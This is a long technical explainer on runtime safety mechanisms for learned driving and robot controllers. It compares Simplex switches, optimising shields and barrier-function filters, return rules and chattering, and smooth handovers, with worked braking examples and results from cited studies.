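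A full-length plan may exist in one period but not in the next. The filter then returns to its most recent full-length plan, whose remaining commands still lead to the terminal set, and searches with a horizon one step shorter. If it fails to find a full-length plan *N* times in a row, the car has reached the terminal set, where a simple controller keeps it safe. This shield therefore contains a baseline controller, but that controller only needs to work in a small set of states, for example by keeping a stopped car stopped.

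This argument needs a perfect model. To allow for error, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits more at each later step of the plan, which leaves room for corrections. In their example, this shrinks the target at the end of a 20-step plan by 38%. The filter also avoids plans through regions where there is too little data for the model to be reliable. If the remaining model error is small enough, the system stays safe with a chosen probability. They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright without going more than five degrees past the top. The pendulum succeeded after eight attempts without breaking the limits, and the filter intervened less as the model improved.

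### Why a shield can allow more than a switch

Simplex has to keep the car in the recoverable set of one fixed baseline controller. An optimising shield only needs a safe command to exist in every state it allows. As Hobbs and colleagues explain, it can therefore use any control-invariant set, in which the safe command need not follow a rule written in advance. Every recoverable set is also control invariant, so the shield's set can be at least as large.

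This freedom doesn't help in straight-line braking, because no command is safer than braking as hard as possible, but it matters once the car can steer. Suppose the next lane is empty, 3.5 m to the side, and the poor road allows 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The car can move across and straighten up in about 1.9 s, covering 37 m at 20 m/s. A Simplex design whose baseline controller only brakes must take over before the gap falls below 50 m. A shield that can also plan a lane change could let the learned driver continue at 20 m/s until the gap is close to 37 m. The 37 m figure ignores the length of the car and the time needed to turn the wheels. If another vehicle enters the next lane, the shield can only brake, and it may already be too late to stop in time.

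Engineers can narrow the difference by giving Simplex a better baseline controller. If they could write and verify one that made the same choices as the optimiser, the two sets would be the same. They can also give Simplex several baseline controllers. An automatic aircraft collision-avoidance system considers nine manoeuvres, and Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach that waits until only one manoeuvre remains available and then uses it. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, let a path-tracking robot's monitor switch between the learned controller and several baseline controllers, and from one baseline controller to another.

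When engineers can't write down a large safe set, they can derive the barrier conditions from a baseline controller. The shield predicts the path the vehicle would take under this controller and imposes one condition for each sampled point on the path, plus one for the end point. It still picks the permitted command nearest to the learned controller's, but it only permits commands from which the baseline controller could recover.

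### When no command passes

An optimising shield cannot send a command if none satisfies all its conditions. For a single condition, engineers must rule this out by showing that in every state of the safe set, some command within the car's limits keeps the rate of change of *h* at or above −*α*(*h*). Many plausible functions fail to meet this requirement, but *d* − *v*²/8 meets it because braking at 4 m/s² holds *h* constant.

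If *h* is the gap *d* alone, for instance, the condition places no limit on the command, because the rate of change of *d* is −*v*, which does not contain the acceleration. Ravaioli and colleagues handle such cases with a higher-order barrier function, which applies the same step twice. The first step gives a new function, −*v* + *cd*, which is non-negative if the speed is at most *c* times the gap. The second step limits the acceleration and requires braking of *cv* when the car is exactly at this maximum speed. To permit 20 m/s at a gap of 50 m, *c* must be 0.4, and the required braking is 8 m/s². The car cannot brake that hard even on a good road. To stay within 4 m/s², the engineer must reduce *c* to 0.2 and accept a gap of 100 m at 20 m/s, twice what the car needs. At 30 m/s, even this value of *c* requires 6 m/s². Ravaioli and colleagues therefore require proof that a safe set is control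 invariant before their library uses it this way. Jäger and colleagues call the construction of a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited commands an open problem.

Conditions can also conflict. A stationary obstacle may require braking of at least 4 m/s² while a rule about a close-following vehicle permits at most 2 m/s². The car can satisfy either condition alone, but not both. The formula in Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial tests each condition separately, which is not enough when there are several. One remedy is to rank the conditions. Ravaioli and colleagues' library can run shields in sequence with increasing priority, each correcting the previous one's output, so the last one prevails. If the obstacle has the highest priority, the car brakes at 4 m/s² and violates the rule about the vehicle behind.

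Even when a solution exists, the computer may not find it in time. A quadratic program is convex, so it has no false minima where a solver could get stuck, and solvers handle it reliably. The shield's problem can take this form only if the command enters the model linearly. Otherwise the shield must solve a harder, non-convex problem, and Jäger and colleagues note that it is difficult to guarantee a maximum computing time for such problems. If the solver overruns and the car keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² from 20 m/s, each missed period uses up three metres of spare distance. A predictive filter can fall back on its plan from the previous period. For a barrier-function shield, Hobbs and colleagues advise adding a backup controller for when the solver finds no solution, so such a shield includes a small Simplex design.

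### When other road users break the model

Each of these methods relies on predicting what other road users will do. Suppose a shield predicts that a car travelling at 10 m/s in the next lane will stay there, so it lets the learned driver overtake at 20 m/s. If the other car pulls out 10 m ahead, the learned driver's car needs a gap of 12.5 m to slow to the same speed on a poor road. No command can then prevent a collision, which happens at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s. On a good road, the cars miss each other by 1.7 m.

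A discrete shield can stop protecting the car altogether once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won in that case, since the shield has to work only in environments that fit the abstraction. From that point every action leads to a winning state, so the shield as constructed would allow them all. A car would need a separate response to this event, such as handing control to a baseline controller.

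A barrier condition behaves better just outside the safe set. At 20 m/s and 49 m, the car is one metre short of the distance it needs, and with *γ* = 10 the limit becomes −6 m/s². On a good road the car can brake that hard and return to the safe set. A predictive filter has no such built-in response, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make it fail. They add a second optimisation problem with soft safety limits, which a plan may exceed for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, which leads the system back towards states where the original filter works. But for a car, the softened limit may be the distance to another vehicle, and the plan with the smallest violation may still include a collision. Hobbs and colleagues point out that returning to the safe set is not always the best response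 in such cases, and cite a method that minimises the damage instead.

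## When does the learned driver get control back, and what causes rapid flipping?

In the original Simplex architecture, an unrecoverable command disabled the complex controller until a person re-enabled it, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. This suits a factory, where an engineer can look for the bug before trusting the new software again, better than it suits a car. In the braking example, the baseline controller stops the car on a good road with 16.7 m to spare, and the car then stays there even if the obstacle was a pedestrian who has since crossed.

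Returning control to the learned driver automatically requires a second rule, the return switch. For safety, this rule must only avoid returning control in a state where the forward switch would trigger immediately. Phan and colleagues point out that the choice among rules that meet this requirement does not affect safety, because the monitor keeps checking every command. The choice does affect how much of the journey the learned driver drives and how often control switches.

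### Latched and unlatched release

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched mechanisms, which return control as soon as the alarm clears, from latched ones, which keep the baseline controller engaged until the system meets a separate release condition. That condition might be a fixed time, a particular position or speed, or a human operator's decision. A latched monitor has to store which controller is driving, whereas an unlatched one can select the controller in each period using only the current state and the proposed command.

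The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system latches only briefly. It holds the recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground, and it is required to end the manoeuvre then. The pilot can also interrupt the manoeuvre. In other latched systems, the main controller may resume only after a computer reset supervised by a person.

### Flipping in the braking example

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 50 m from the obstacle, so it has no distance to spare. The road is good, and the learned driver proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² in every period. At acceleration *a*, the spare distance *d* − *v*²/8 shrinks by 1 + *a*/4 metres for every metre the car travels. Braking at 6 m/s² therefore adds 0.5 m of spare distance per metre travelled, while accelerating at 2 m/s² removes 1.5 m.

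An unlatched monitor rejects the first proposal, and the baseline controller brakes. After three periods the car has slowed to 18.2 m/s and regained 2.87 m of margin. Accelerating at +2 m/s² for a tenth of a second would now use up 2.75 m, so the monitor allows the command. The car accelerates for one period, which leaves almost no margin, and then brakes for about three more. This pattern repeats until the car stops, because the ratio of margin gained by braking to margin lost by accelerating is the same at every speed.

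The average acceleration over four periods is (3 × (−6) + 2)/4 = −4 m/s², the same as the shield commands at that boundary. But the shield holds −4 m/s² steadily, while the unlatched switch makes the acceleration jump by 8 m/s², between −6 and +2. Control switches 29 times in the about five seconds before the car stops. This rapid flipping is called chattering. It happens here because the baseline controller brakes harder than necessary and the return rule gives control back to the learned driver at the first opportunity, even without sensor noise or a software fault.

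A stricter return rule reduces the flipping. With hysteresis, the threshold for release is stricter than the one for the alarm. The monitor might switch to the baseline controller when the spare distance is about to run out and return control only when it has reached 10 m. To regain 10 m the car must brake over 20 m, which takes about 1.2 s and slows it to about 12.6 m/s. Engineers can also impose a dwell time, a minimum period in which the baseline controller stays in charge. For the same car and the same stubborn learned driver, the rules compare as follows:

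| Return rule | First spell of braking | Speed at first return | Changes of controller before the car stops | Gap when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as a command passes | 0.3 s | 18.2 m/s | 29 | about 0.1 m |
| After a dwell time of 1 s | 1.0 s | 14 m/s | 7 | about 1.5 m |
| After regaining 10 m | about 1.2 s | about 12.6 m/s | 3 | about 8 m |
| When a person allows it | 3.3 s | no return | 1 | 16.7 m |

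Under the 10 m rule, the learned driver doesn't get control back after the car stops unless the obstacle moves. The car comes to rest about 8 m from the obstacle, and a stationary car's spare distance is just the gap, so it stays below 10 m. This happens even if the learned driver could have steered round the obstacle. With the 1 s dwell time, the learned driver does get control back after the stop, and if it still proposes to accelerate, the car creeps towards the obstacle in small lurches. Neither outcome is unsafe, but an engineer would probably want a different return rule for a stationary car.

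### Why dwell times can be long

A dwell time, the minimum time a system must stay under one controller before switching, comes from the theory of switched systems. Two controllers that are each stable on their own can produce growing oscillations if a system switches between them too quickly, and the dwell time lets the disturbance die down first. Jäger and colleagues used this rule for the delivery robot in their 2025 study. In simulation, they recorded how long the baseline controller took to bring the robot within 10 cm of its path and keep it there for 1.5 s. The slowest case took 12.45 s, and they used that as the dwell time for every intervention.

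At the baseline controller's average speed of 0.49 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in 12.45 s. The square test track's straights were only 7.5 m and 10 m long, so after a single intervention at a corner, the baseline controller drove most of the next straight. This helps explain why the robot with the monitor was hardly faster on that track than the baseline controller alone. Jäger and colleagues suggest using an average dwell time instead, which permits some quick returns if switches are far enough apart on average, but they warn that it would need stricter monitoring.

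A dwell time must apply only to the baseline controller. If the learned driver were also guaranteed one second of control, it could accelerate from 20 m/s for that whole second and use up 31.5 m of spare distance before the monitor could act.

Switching can also lengthen the dwell time a system needs. In *SL1-Simplex* (2020), a design for regulating the speed of self-driving vehicles, controllers track a reference speed that changes when the system switches between vehicle models. If the reference drops from 20 to 15 m/s, the speed error jumps by 5 m/s even though the car's speed has not changed. This jump can push the error outside the range the new controller can handle, so the previous controller needs a longer dwell time to reduce the error far enough before the switch.

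### Retraining the learned driver before it returns

A fixed wait does not correct the behaviour that caused the intervention. Phan and colleagues designed the Neural Simplex Architecture to return control automatically and to retrain the learned controller while it is out of action. They propose two return rules, both of which require more than the absence of an alarm. The simpler rule returns control when the state is far enough from the boundary at which the forward switch triggers. The other simulates the learned controller for the next few steps and returns control only if it would not trigger the forward switch in that time.

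The second rule considers the learned driver's current behaviour. In the braking example with a one-second simulation, a learned driver that keeps proposing +2 m/s² has to wait about two seconds, until the car has slowed to about 8 m/s. One that has started to propose −4 m/s² gets control back in the next period, because that command would never trigger the monitor. An earlier rule that Phan and colleagues cite checks whether the system would stay safe for two steps under any controller, so it treats both drivers alike and is more conservative.

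However, the simulation has to supply the learned driver's inputs. That is manageable when the inputs are a few measurements, but for a network that drives from camera images, the monitor would have to generate the images the camera would record over the next second.

The learned controller is retrained while the baseline controller drives. It continues to propose commands, which have no effect on the vehicle. For each proposal, the program simulates one step to see where it would have led and uses the result as a training example. A proposal that would have triggered the forward switch receives a large penalty. Phan and colleagues avoided training on the baseline controller's own commands because the learned controller might then imitate the baseline and lose its performance advantage.

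A test on a simulated inverted pendulum supports this choice. The test used controllers trained for a million steps with two learning algorithms. When a controller issued an unrecoverable command, one version of the training replaced it with the baseline controller's safe command and learned from that, while the other penalised it and ended the attempt. Controllers from the first version produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Those from the second produced none in 1,000 runs of 500 steps. The result also matters for shields, because Alshiekh and colleagues had warned that a driver trained on a shield's replacement actions may keep proposing unsafe ones.

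### The ground-rover test

The main driving test of the Neural Simplex Architecture used a simulated rover, a disc 20 cm across that had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover had 32 distance sensors, a top speed of 0.8 m/s and a control period of 0.1 s, and it could stop from full speed in 0.2 m. The baseline controller had to stop it at least 0.2 m from any obstacle, and the designers added 1 cm for the blind spots between sensors. At full speed, the monitor therefore switched to the baseline controller if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle.

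The learned controller regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away. This threshold includes an additional 0.4 m, the distance the rover can cover in five periods, so the monitor would not trigger again in the next four. This distance hysteresis guarantees the learned controller a minimum time in control without delaying the switch to the baseline controller. After braking to a stop, the baseline controller also avoided the deadlock of the stationary car by picking a safe direction at random, turning the rover and driving that way until the return condition held or it had to stop again.

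The forward switch triggered in 456 of 10,000 runs from random starting points. The baseline controller was in control for 70,974 steps in total, or about 16 s for each of those 456 runs. This is longer than an average run with the initial learned controller alone, which lasted about 14 s. Each step under the baseline controller also produced one retraining update.

Phan and colleagues then tested successive versions of the learned controller from the same 1,000 starting points, stopping a run if the forward switch would have triggered:

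| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward switch would trigger | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Time ran out | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

At first, the controller became safer partly because it reached its destination less often, and only the last version improved on every measure. Extending the original training by three million steps helped less than the 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on places where the controller had just got into trouble. However, the obstacles were in the same positions in training and testing, and the rover drove in the same simulator that generated its training examples. On a road, errors in the simulator would enter the training examples, and the next difficult situation might look different from the last.

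In a second case study, Phan and colleagues deliberately under-trained a controller for an artificial pancreas. The baseline controller just turned off the insulin pump. The forward switch triggered in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

### Do optimising shields chatter too?

Researchers disagree about which design chatters. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with mechanisms that choose among a few fixed commands, as Simplex does. Their remedies include hysteresis and blending the two controllers' commands, which *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses to avoid a sudden handover. As an alternative, they recommend an optimising filter, whose command varies smoothly and so eliminates the chatter. Jäger and colleagues (2026) instead attribute chattering to filters based on control barrier functions. They argue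 that small fluctuations near the boundary repeatedly turn the safety condition on and off, which makes the commands uneven and wears out the actuators. This is one of their reasons for choosing Simplex.

Hobbs and colleagues say a mechanism chatters if its output does not vary smoothly with the state or the proposed command, whereas Jäger and colleagues use "chattering" to mean a rapid change of command over time. A latched Simplex switch chatters in the first sense, because a difference of a few centimetres in the gap can change the commanded acceleration from +2 to −6 m/s², but it may go for minutes without switching again.

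In the braking example, the barrier-function shield behaves as Hobbs and colleagues describe. It settles at a steady −4 m/s². The command doesn't jump when the safety condition turns on or off, because the shield sends the lower of two values, and they are equal at that moment.

Sensor errors that vary from one period to the next make the shield's braking vary too. At 20 m/s with *γ* = 10, an error of 0.1 m/s in the measured speed shifts the shield's limit by 1 m/s², and an error of 0.2 m in the gap shifts it by 0.4 m/s². With *γ* = 1, these shifts are a tenth as large. Under the same noise, a basic unlatched switch changes the acceleration by 8 m/s² whenever the measured state crosses its threshold, so noise alone does not make the shield worse than the switch.

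*Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2024) analyses a more serious cause of rapid flipping. A barrier-function filter can limit a command only if the command directly affects how fast the barrier function *h* changes. In states where it has no direct effect, the filter becomes inactive and passes any command the vehicle can carry out. In continuous time this may do no harm, because the filter becomes active again an instant later. But a real controller holds each command for a whole period, during which the vehicle can overshoot the boundary. The filter then makes a strong correction, and the sequence can repeat. The same happens to a lesser degree in states where the command's effect is weak. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*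 (2024) defines chattering as frequent switching between an active and an inactive filter.

The lane example from Hobbs and colleagues' tutorial shows how this happens. Its safe set is the ellipse *V* ≤ 1, where the Lyapunov function *V* depends on the car's scaled position in the lane, *x*₁, and its sideways speed, *x*₂. Suppose a filter with *h* = 1 − *V* replaces the switch, and the learned driver always proposes the maximum sideways acceleration of +1, away from the centre. The acceleration *u* changes *V* at the rate (0.2*x*₁ + 2.2*x*₂)*u*. At the outermost point of the ellipse, where *x*₁ = 0.92 and *x*₂ = −0.08, the factor in brackets is zero and the filter is inactive.

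In continuous time, the filter would bring the car to rest close to that point, at a position of 0.913, and hold the acceleration at zero. With *γ* = 10 and a control period of 0.1 time units, however, it overcorrects. The command has so little effect on *V* there that the filter applies 2.2 times the correction needed to cancel a small sideways speed. The speed therefore changes sign each period, and the deviation grows by about 27% each time. After a few dozen periods, the acceleration alternates between values close to +1 and −1. Halving the control period or reducing *γ* to 1 stops the flipping.

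Hobbs and colleagues are therefore right about filters that run fast enough for the chosen *γ* and whose commands clearly affect *h* throughout the boundary region, while Jäger and colleagues are right about filters that run slowly, receive noisy measurements, or operate near states where the command loses its effect. Such states are hard to avoid. Brunke and colleagues cite a proof that every bounded safe set described by a single smooth barrier function contains some. Even the braking car has them, since the commanded acceleration has no immediate effect on its stopping distance when it is stationary.

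The comparison also depends on which remedies for chattering each design receives. Jäger and colleagues gave their Simplex controller hysteresis and did not run a barrier-function filter on their robot. Brunke and colleagues address chattering in such filters by combining several barrier functions, chosen so that when one becomes inactive another still limits the command. They also derive a maximum control period that keeps the vehicle safe. In flights with a small quadrotor, a filter with one barrier function chattered and let the aircraft leave the safe set, while their combined filter kept it inside.

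### Returning control inside a smaller region

The 2026 controller from Jäger and colleagues drops the earlier design's fixed dwell time. It again steers a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path, now with a top speed of 1.5 m/s and a control period of 0.05 s. It has two baseline controllers, one with a target speed of 1.5 m/s and another with a target speed of 1.0 m/s that can recover from more states.

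For each baseline controller, the researchers first computed a contraction ellipsoid, a region of small position and heading errors in which neighbouring trajectories converge for any path curvature in the design range. They then used reachability analysis to find a larger region from which the robot always enters the ellipsoid without straying more than 1 m. They computed separate larger regions for different path curvatures, and at run time the monitor uses only those that match the path ahead. One baseline controller took about 100 minutes to analyse on a laptop.

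The monitor accepts a proposed command if at least one of the two baseline controllers could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, the one that last qualified takes over. During the recovery, the monitor may hand over from one baseline controller to the other, but only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so the two can't alternate. The learned controller gets control back when

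*xᵀPx* ≤ *αc*,

where *x* contains the two errors, *P* and *c* define the ellipsoid's shape and size, and *α* is a hysteresis ratio between 0 and 1. With *α* = 0.8, the left-hand side must fall to 80% of its value at the ellipsoid's edge.

The alarm triggers at the edge of the larger region and the learned driver regains control inside the ellipsoid, so the space between them already provides hysteresis. This explains why changing *α* from 0.8 to 1.0 had no systematic effect on the robot's deviation in the simulations with wheel slip and sensor noise. However, the paper does not report how many rapid switches occurred for each *α*.

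Jäger and colleagues argue that dwell times are unnecessary because the quantity *xᵀPx* guarantees stability under arbitrary switching within the ellipsoid. This requires the quantity to shrink under every controller. They verified this for the baseline controllers, but nobody can assume it of an unverified learned controller, which might drive the robot straight out of the ellipsoid again. The monitor would still intervene at the outer edge, so the robot would be safe, but it might travel back and forth between the two boundaries.

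### How the robot performed

Jäger and colleagues tested the design in simulations that used the same equations as the analysis, and it worked as intended. They reversed a working controller's steering for three seconds to imitate a fault. Across 1,000 runs with both baseline controllers available, the robot never strayed more than 0.967 m from its path. The baseline controllers stayed in control for 2.5 s on average, compared with a fixed 12.45 s in the 2025 design, though the earlier robot was also slower. Having both available let the monitor switch to them slightly later, at an average deviation of 0.439 m, compared with 0.406 m with only the slower one and 0.392 m with only the faster one.

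On the real robot, checking one control period ahead was not enough. The analysis had left out wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. The researchers compensated by having the monitor predict further ahead, which makes it switch earlier. They drove circles with radii between about 1.1 m and 5 m, with each baseline controller alone and with both. The totals from all these tests are:

| Prediction | Largest deviation | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit |
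|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

A more realistic simulation had suggested that 0.5 s would be enough. On the robot, all three violations with that setting occurred when both baseline controllers were available. The researchers attribute such violations to switching to the faster baseline controller during a recovery, so the extra controller added a risk as well as benefits. They chose the prediction time by trial, and the formal proof does not cover that choice.

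The 129 interventions also show a limit of the return rule. Jäger and colleagues injected between 5 and 10 faults in each of the nine combinations of circle and controllers, or at most 90 per row of the table, so many of the interventions must have been repeats or false alarms. On the largest circle, there were 80 interventions for at most 30 faults. These lasted seconds rather than tenths of a second, so this was not chattering, but control still switched more often than the faults required. One possible reason is that the return rule checks the robot's position and heading but not the learned controller. If the fault is still present when the robot reaches the ellipsoid, control goes back to a faulty controller. Phan and colleagues' rule of simulating the learned controller first might have prevented that.

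The rule also allows very short interventions. In one run, the navigation software recalculated the path and the estimated curvature jumped, which set off the alarm for a single control period. The robot was probably well inside the ellipsoid, so nothing delayed the return to the learned driver. Hysteresis in the robot's state gives little protection against an alarm caused by a change in the path data. A short dwell time would have prevented the quick return, but only by prolonging an unnecessary intervention.

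The last test used a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. On an urban track, with a prediction time of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.411 m of its path in all three runs. The baseline controllers intervened once per run, for about a second, in the final sharp bend. This count excludes interventions at the start and end of the track, which the researchers attributed to discontinuities there. Over 81,749 control periods on the circles, the monitor's calculations took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. The worst case was less than 10% of a period, but nobody has yet explained why it was so much slower than the average.

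### How long a shield may go on correcting

A shield that tests only whether the next state is safe needs no switch back to the learned controller, but one that also enforces rules about the order or duration of actions may have to keep overriding for several steps. If the shield in the hot-water example closes the valve, it has to keep the valve closed for three seconds, whatever the learned controller proposes during that time.

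*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) limits the length of such periods. Once a violation has become unavoidable for some possible future inputs, a *k*-stabilizing shield may deviate from the original controller's output for at most *k* consecutive steps before it must follow the controller again. An algorithm checks in advance whether a shield can guarantee this for a given *k* by solving a safety game. For some sets of rules, no finite *k* works.

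Bloem and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with traffic lights at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, and both lights must be red for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield can either keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. If it keeps the farm road green and the controller gives the highway green at the next step, the shield has to correct again, because both lights must be red first. If it turns both lights red immediately, it can accept any permitted combination at the next step. Both corrections are safe, but turning both lights red is better because it can let the shield stop correcting sooner.

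The controller's wrong output may have stood for either of the permitted ones, so the shield tracks both possibilities and rules one out when later outputs contradict it. It counts a second violation only if a new output fits none of the remaining possibilities.

If a second violation occurs during the recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode in which it still enforces the safety rules but no longer limits its deviations from the controller's output. A controller therefore regains its influence within *k* steps of an isolated mistake, but loses its protection against unnecessary corrections if it makes several mistakes in quick succession. The shield then behaves more like a latched Simplex design, in which safety no longer depends on what the learned driver proposes.

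## What happens to the car during a handover?

Even a single switch to the baseline controller can jolt the car, because the two controllers rarely issue the same command at that moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that can intervene only by braking as hard as possible, which may feel abrupt to passengers and may interrupt on-board equipment.

In the braking example, suppose the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the baseline controller takes over and brakes at 6 m/s². The seat was pushing a 75 kg passenger forward with 150 N, and now the seat belt has to hold the passenger back with 450 N. How this feels also depends on the jerk, the rate at which the acceleration changes. If the braking force takes 0.4 s to build up, the jerk is 8/0.4 = 20 m/s³. Spreading the change over two seconds would reduce the jerk to 4 m/s³, but the car would cover almost 40 m in that time.

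The car behind must also react to this change. Suppose it is also travelling at 20 m/s, and its driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of 20 m if the front car brakes at 6 m/s², but only 6 m if the front car brakes at 4 m/s². The hard braking that saved the Simplex car from the patch of ice therefore makes a collision from behind more likely.

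### Braking in a bend

Braking and cornering share a tyre's limited grip. In a simple model, the tyres on the poor road can accelerate the car by at most 4 m/s² in any direction. A car that rounds a bend of 133 m radius at 20 m/s needs 3 m/s² sideways, which leaves √(4² − 3²) ≈ 2.6 m/s² for braking. If a baseline controller commands 6 m/s² of braking there, the total required acceleration is 6.7 m/s², so the tyres slide and the car runs wide.

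A better baseline controller would start braking at 2.6 m/s² and brake harder as the car slows and needs less grip for the bend. It would stop the car in 56.5 m, measured along the road, compared with 50 m on a straight. A monitor that used the straight-line figure would switch to the baseline controller too late.

Braking also shifts weight onto the front wheels. With typical dimensions (a centre of gravity 0.55 m high and 2.7 m between the axles), braking at 6 m/s² takes about a quarter of the load off the rear wheels. The rear wheels then have less sideways grip to hold the car in the bend, and the rear may slide outwards.

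A jump in steering is more dangerous at higher speeds, because the sideways acceleration for a given steering angle grows with the square of the speed. At 5 m/s, turning the front wheels by one extra degree adds about 0.16 m/s². At 20 m/s it adds 2.6 m/s², so on the poor road a sudden 1.6-degree difference between the controllers' steering angles would use up all the grip.

### A baseline controller with stale memory

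The baseline controller in the braking example always brakes at the same rate, so it has no memory. Controllers that hold a speed or a lane position usually have some memory. A common kind adds up its past errors and corrects more strongly the longer an error lasts. This works while the controller is driving, but if it only runs in the background, it keeps adding up errors it can't correct.

A baseline controller might aim for 15 m/s and command the acceleration 0.4*e* + 0.05*I*, where *e* is the target speed minus the actual speed and *I* is the sum of *e* over time. If the learned driver has been travelling at 20 m/s for 30 s, *e* is −5 m/s and *I* is −150 m. When the baseline controller takes over, it commands −2 m/s² for the current error and another −7.5 m/s² for the accumulated error. The car brakes at its limit and slows to below 2 m/s before it speeds up again, although it only needed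 to slow to 15 m/s.

Control engineers prevent this with bumpless transfer, which adjusts the incoming controller so that its first command matches the outgoing controller's last command. In the example, the software would ignore the accumulated errors and set *I* so that the formula gives that same command.

Controllers with more complicated memories need more elaborate versions. *H∞ Loop-shaping for Power Tracking Control of Wind Turbines* (2025) runs two controllers in parallel, one to maximise power and one to follow a power target. At the switch, it computes the internal state that would have let the incoming controller most closely reproduce the turbine's recent inputs and outputs, and starts the controller from that state. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) avoids much of this work by having each controller calculate only a change to the current command. Both controllers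 feed the same running total, so the command doesn't jump when one replaces the other. In an experiment, this worked even when the switch came during a transient.

The software can also delay the switch. *A decentralized scalable approach to voltage control of DC islanded microgrids* (2015) lets the incoming controller track the active command and advises waiting until the two commands are similar. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) delays the switch to a simplified controller until the disturbance from an earlier change has died down. It notes that bumpless methods usually require a precise model of the whole system.

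Besides improving comfort, smoother commands can protect hardware. In a circuit example in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024), they prevented oscillations that could have burnt out components. None of these systems was a car, though, and an emergency handover in a car adds a difficulty that a planned change of operating mode doesn't.

### Matching a command that the monitor has just rejected

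If the baseline controller starts by matching the learned driver's unsafe command, it does what the monitor has just rejected. The speed controller above would continue to accelerate at 2 m/s², and still be accelerating at about 1.1 m/s² a second later. Waiting for the commands to converge is no better, because they never will if the learned driver keeps commanding acceleration while the baseline controller commands braking.

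A smooth emergency handover therefore needs extra distance. Suppose the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² at 20 m/s, and the baseline controller changes this at a constant jerk *J* until the car brakes at the 4 m/s² assumed for a poor road. The change takes 6/*J* seconds and covers 120/*J* metres, and it leaves the car travelling at 20 − 6/*J* m/s. Adding the distance it then needs to stop gives the total:

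| Jerk during the handover | Gap needed when the baseline controller takes over |
|---|---|
| No limit | 50.0 m |
| 20 m/s³ | 54.5 m |
| 10 m/s³ | 59.0 m |
| 5 m/s³ | 68.2 m |
| 2 m/s³ | 96.1 m |

A jerk limit of 10 m/s³ adds 9 m to the gap, which may be acceptable, but a limit of 2 m/s³ nearly doubles the gap. Whatever the limit, the engineer has to include the transition when calculating the recoverable set, because a set calculated for a controller that brakes at full strength immediately doesn't apply to one that builds up braking gradually. The engineer might also let the braking command jump but match the steering command across the handover, because a jump in steering could make the car lose grip.

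Bumpless transfer suits the return switch better, because the car is then in a safe state and the switch isn't urgent. A neural network without memory has no internal state to adjust, so this method can't match its first command to the baseline controller's. The software can instead limit how fast the final command changes, or wait until the network's proposed commands are close to the baseline controller's. A network with memory should keep receiving sensor data while the baseline controller drives, or its memory will be out of date when it takes over again.

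### Blending on the DeepNNCar

Blending replaces the switch with a weighted average of the two commands:

*u* = *w*ₗ*u*ₗ + *w*ᵦ*u*ᵦ, with *w*ₗ + *w*ᵦ = 1.

Here *u*ₗ is the learned driver's command and *u*ᵦ is the baseline controller's. An ordinary Simplex switch allows only the weights 1 and 0. In *Augmenting Learning Components for Safety in Resource Constrained Autonomous Robots*, Ramakrishna, Dubey and colleagues (2019) tried weights between 0 and 1 on the DeepNNCar, a one-tenth-scale model car. Its learned driver was a neural network that calculated a steering angle from a camera image and the car's speed.

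The other controller, which served as the baseline, used lane markings in the image to choose between steering straight ahead, 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right. It was unverified and classified the track correctly in only 89.6% of 3,000 test images. Ramakrishna and colleagues found that it was safer than the network in bends but less safe on straights. They chose blending partly because a hard switch to such a controller would not guarantee safety.

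They tested two ways of setting the weights. The simpler one let the network steer alone unless its angle differed from the lane-following controller's by more than a threshold. Above the threshold, it gave the network a weight of 0.8 and the lane-following controller 0.2, values found by trial and error. For example, if the network proposed 10 degrees right and the lane-following controller 30, the car steered 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 degrees right, whereas a hard switch would have jumped to 30.

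The other way was to learn the weights by reinforcement learning. At each step, the software could raise or lower the network's weight by 0.05 or leave it alone, and could likewise raise, lower or keep the speed, which made nine possible actions. The reward was

*r* = *V* − *Vt*,

where *V* is the speed and *t* is 0 if the camera sees both lane markings, ½ if it sees one, and 10 if it sees neither. At 0.4 m/s, the car earned 0.4 for staying in the middle, 0.2 for drifting and −3.6 for leaving the track. The software recorded the value of each action in a table over 1,000 training steps and then picked the best entry for each state. On straights it settled on weights of about 0.95 and 0.05, close to bends on 0.85 and 0.15, and in bends on 0.80 and 0.20.

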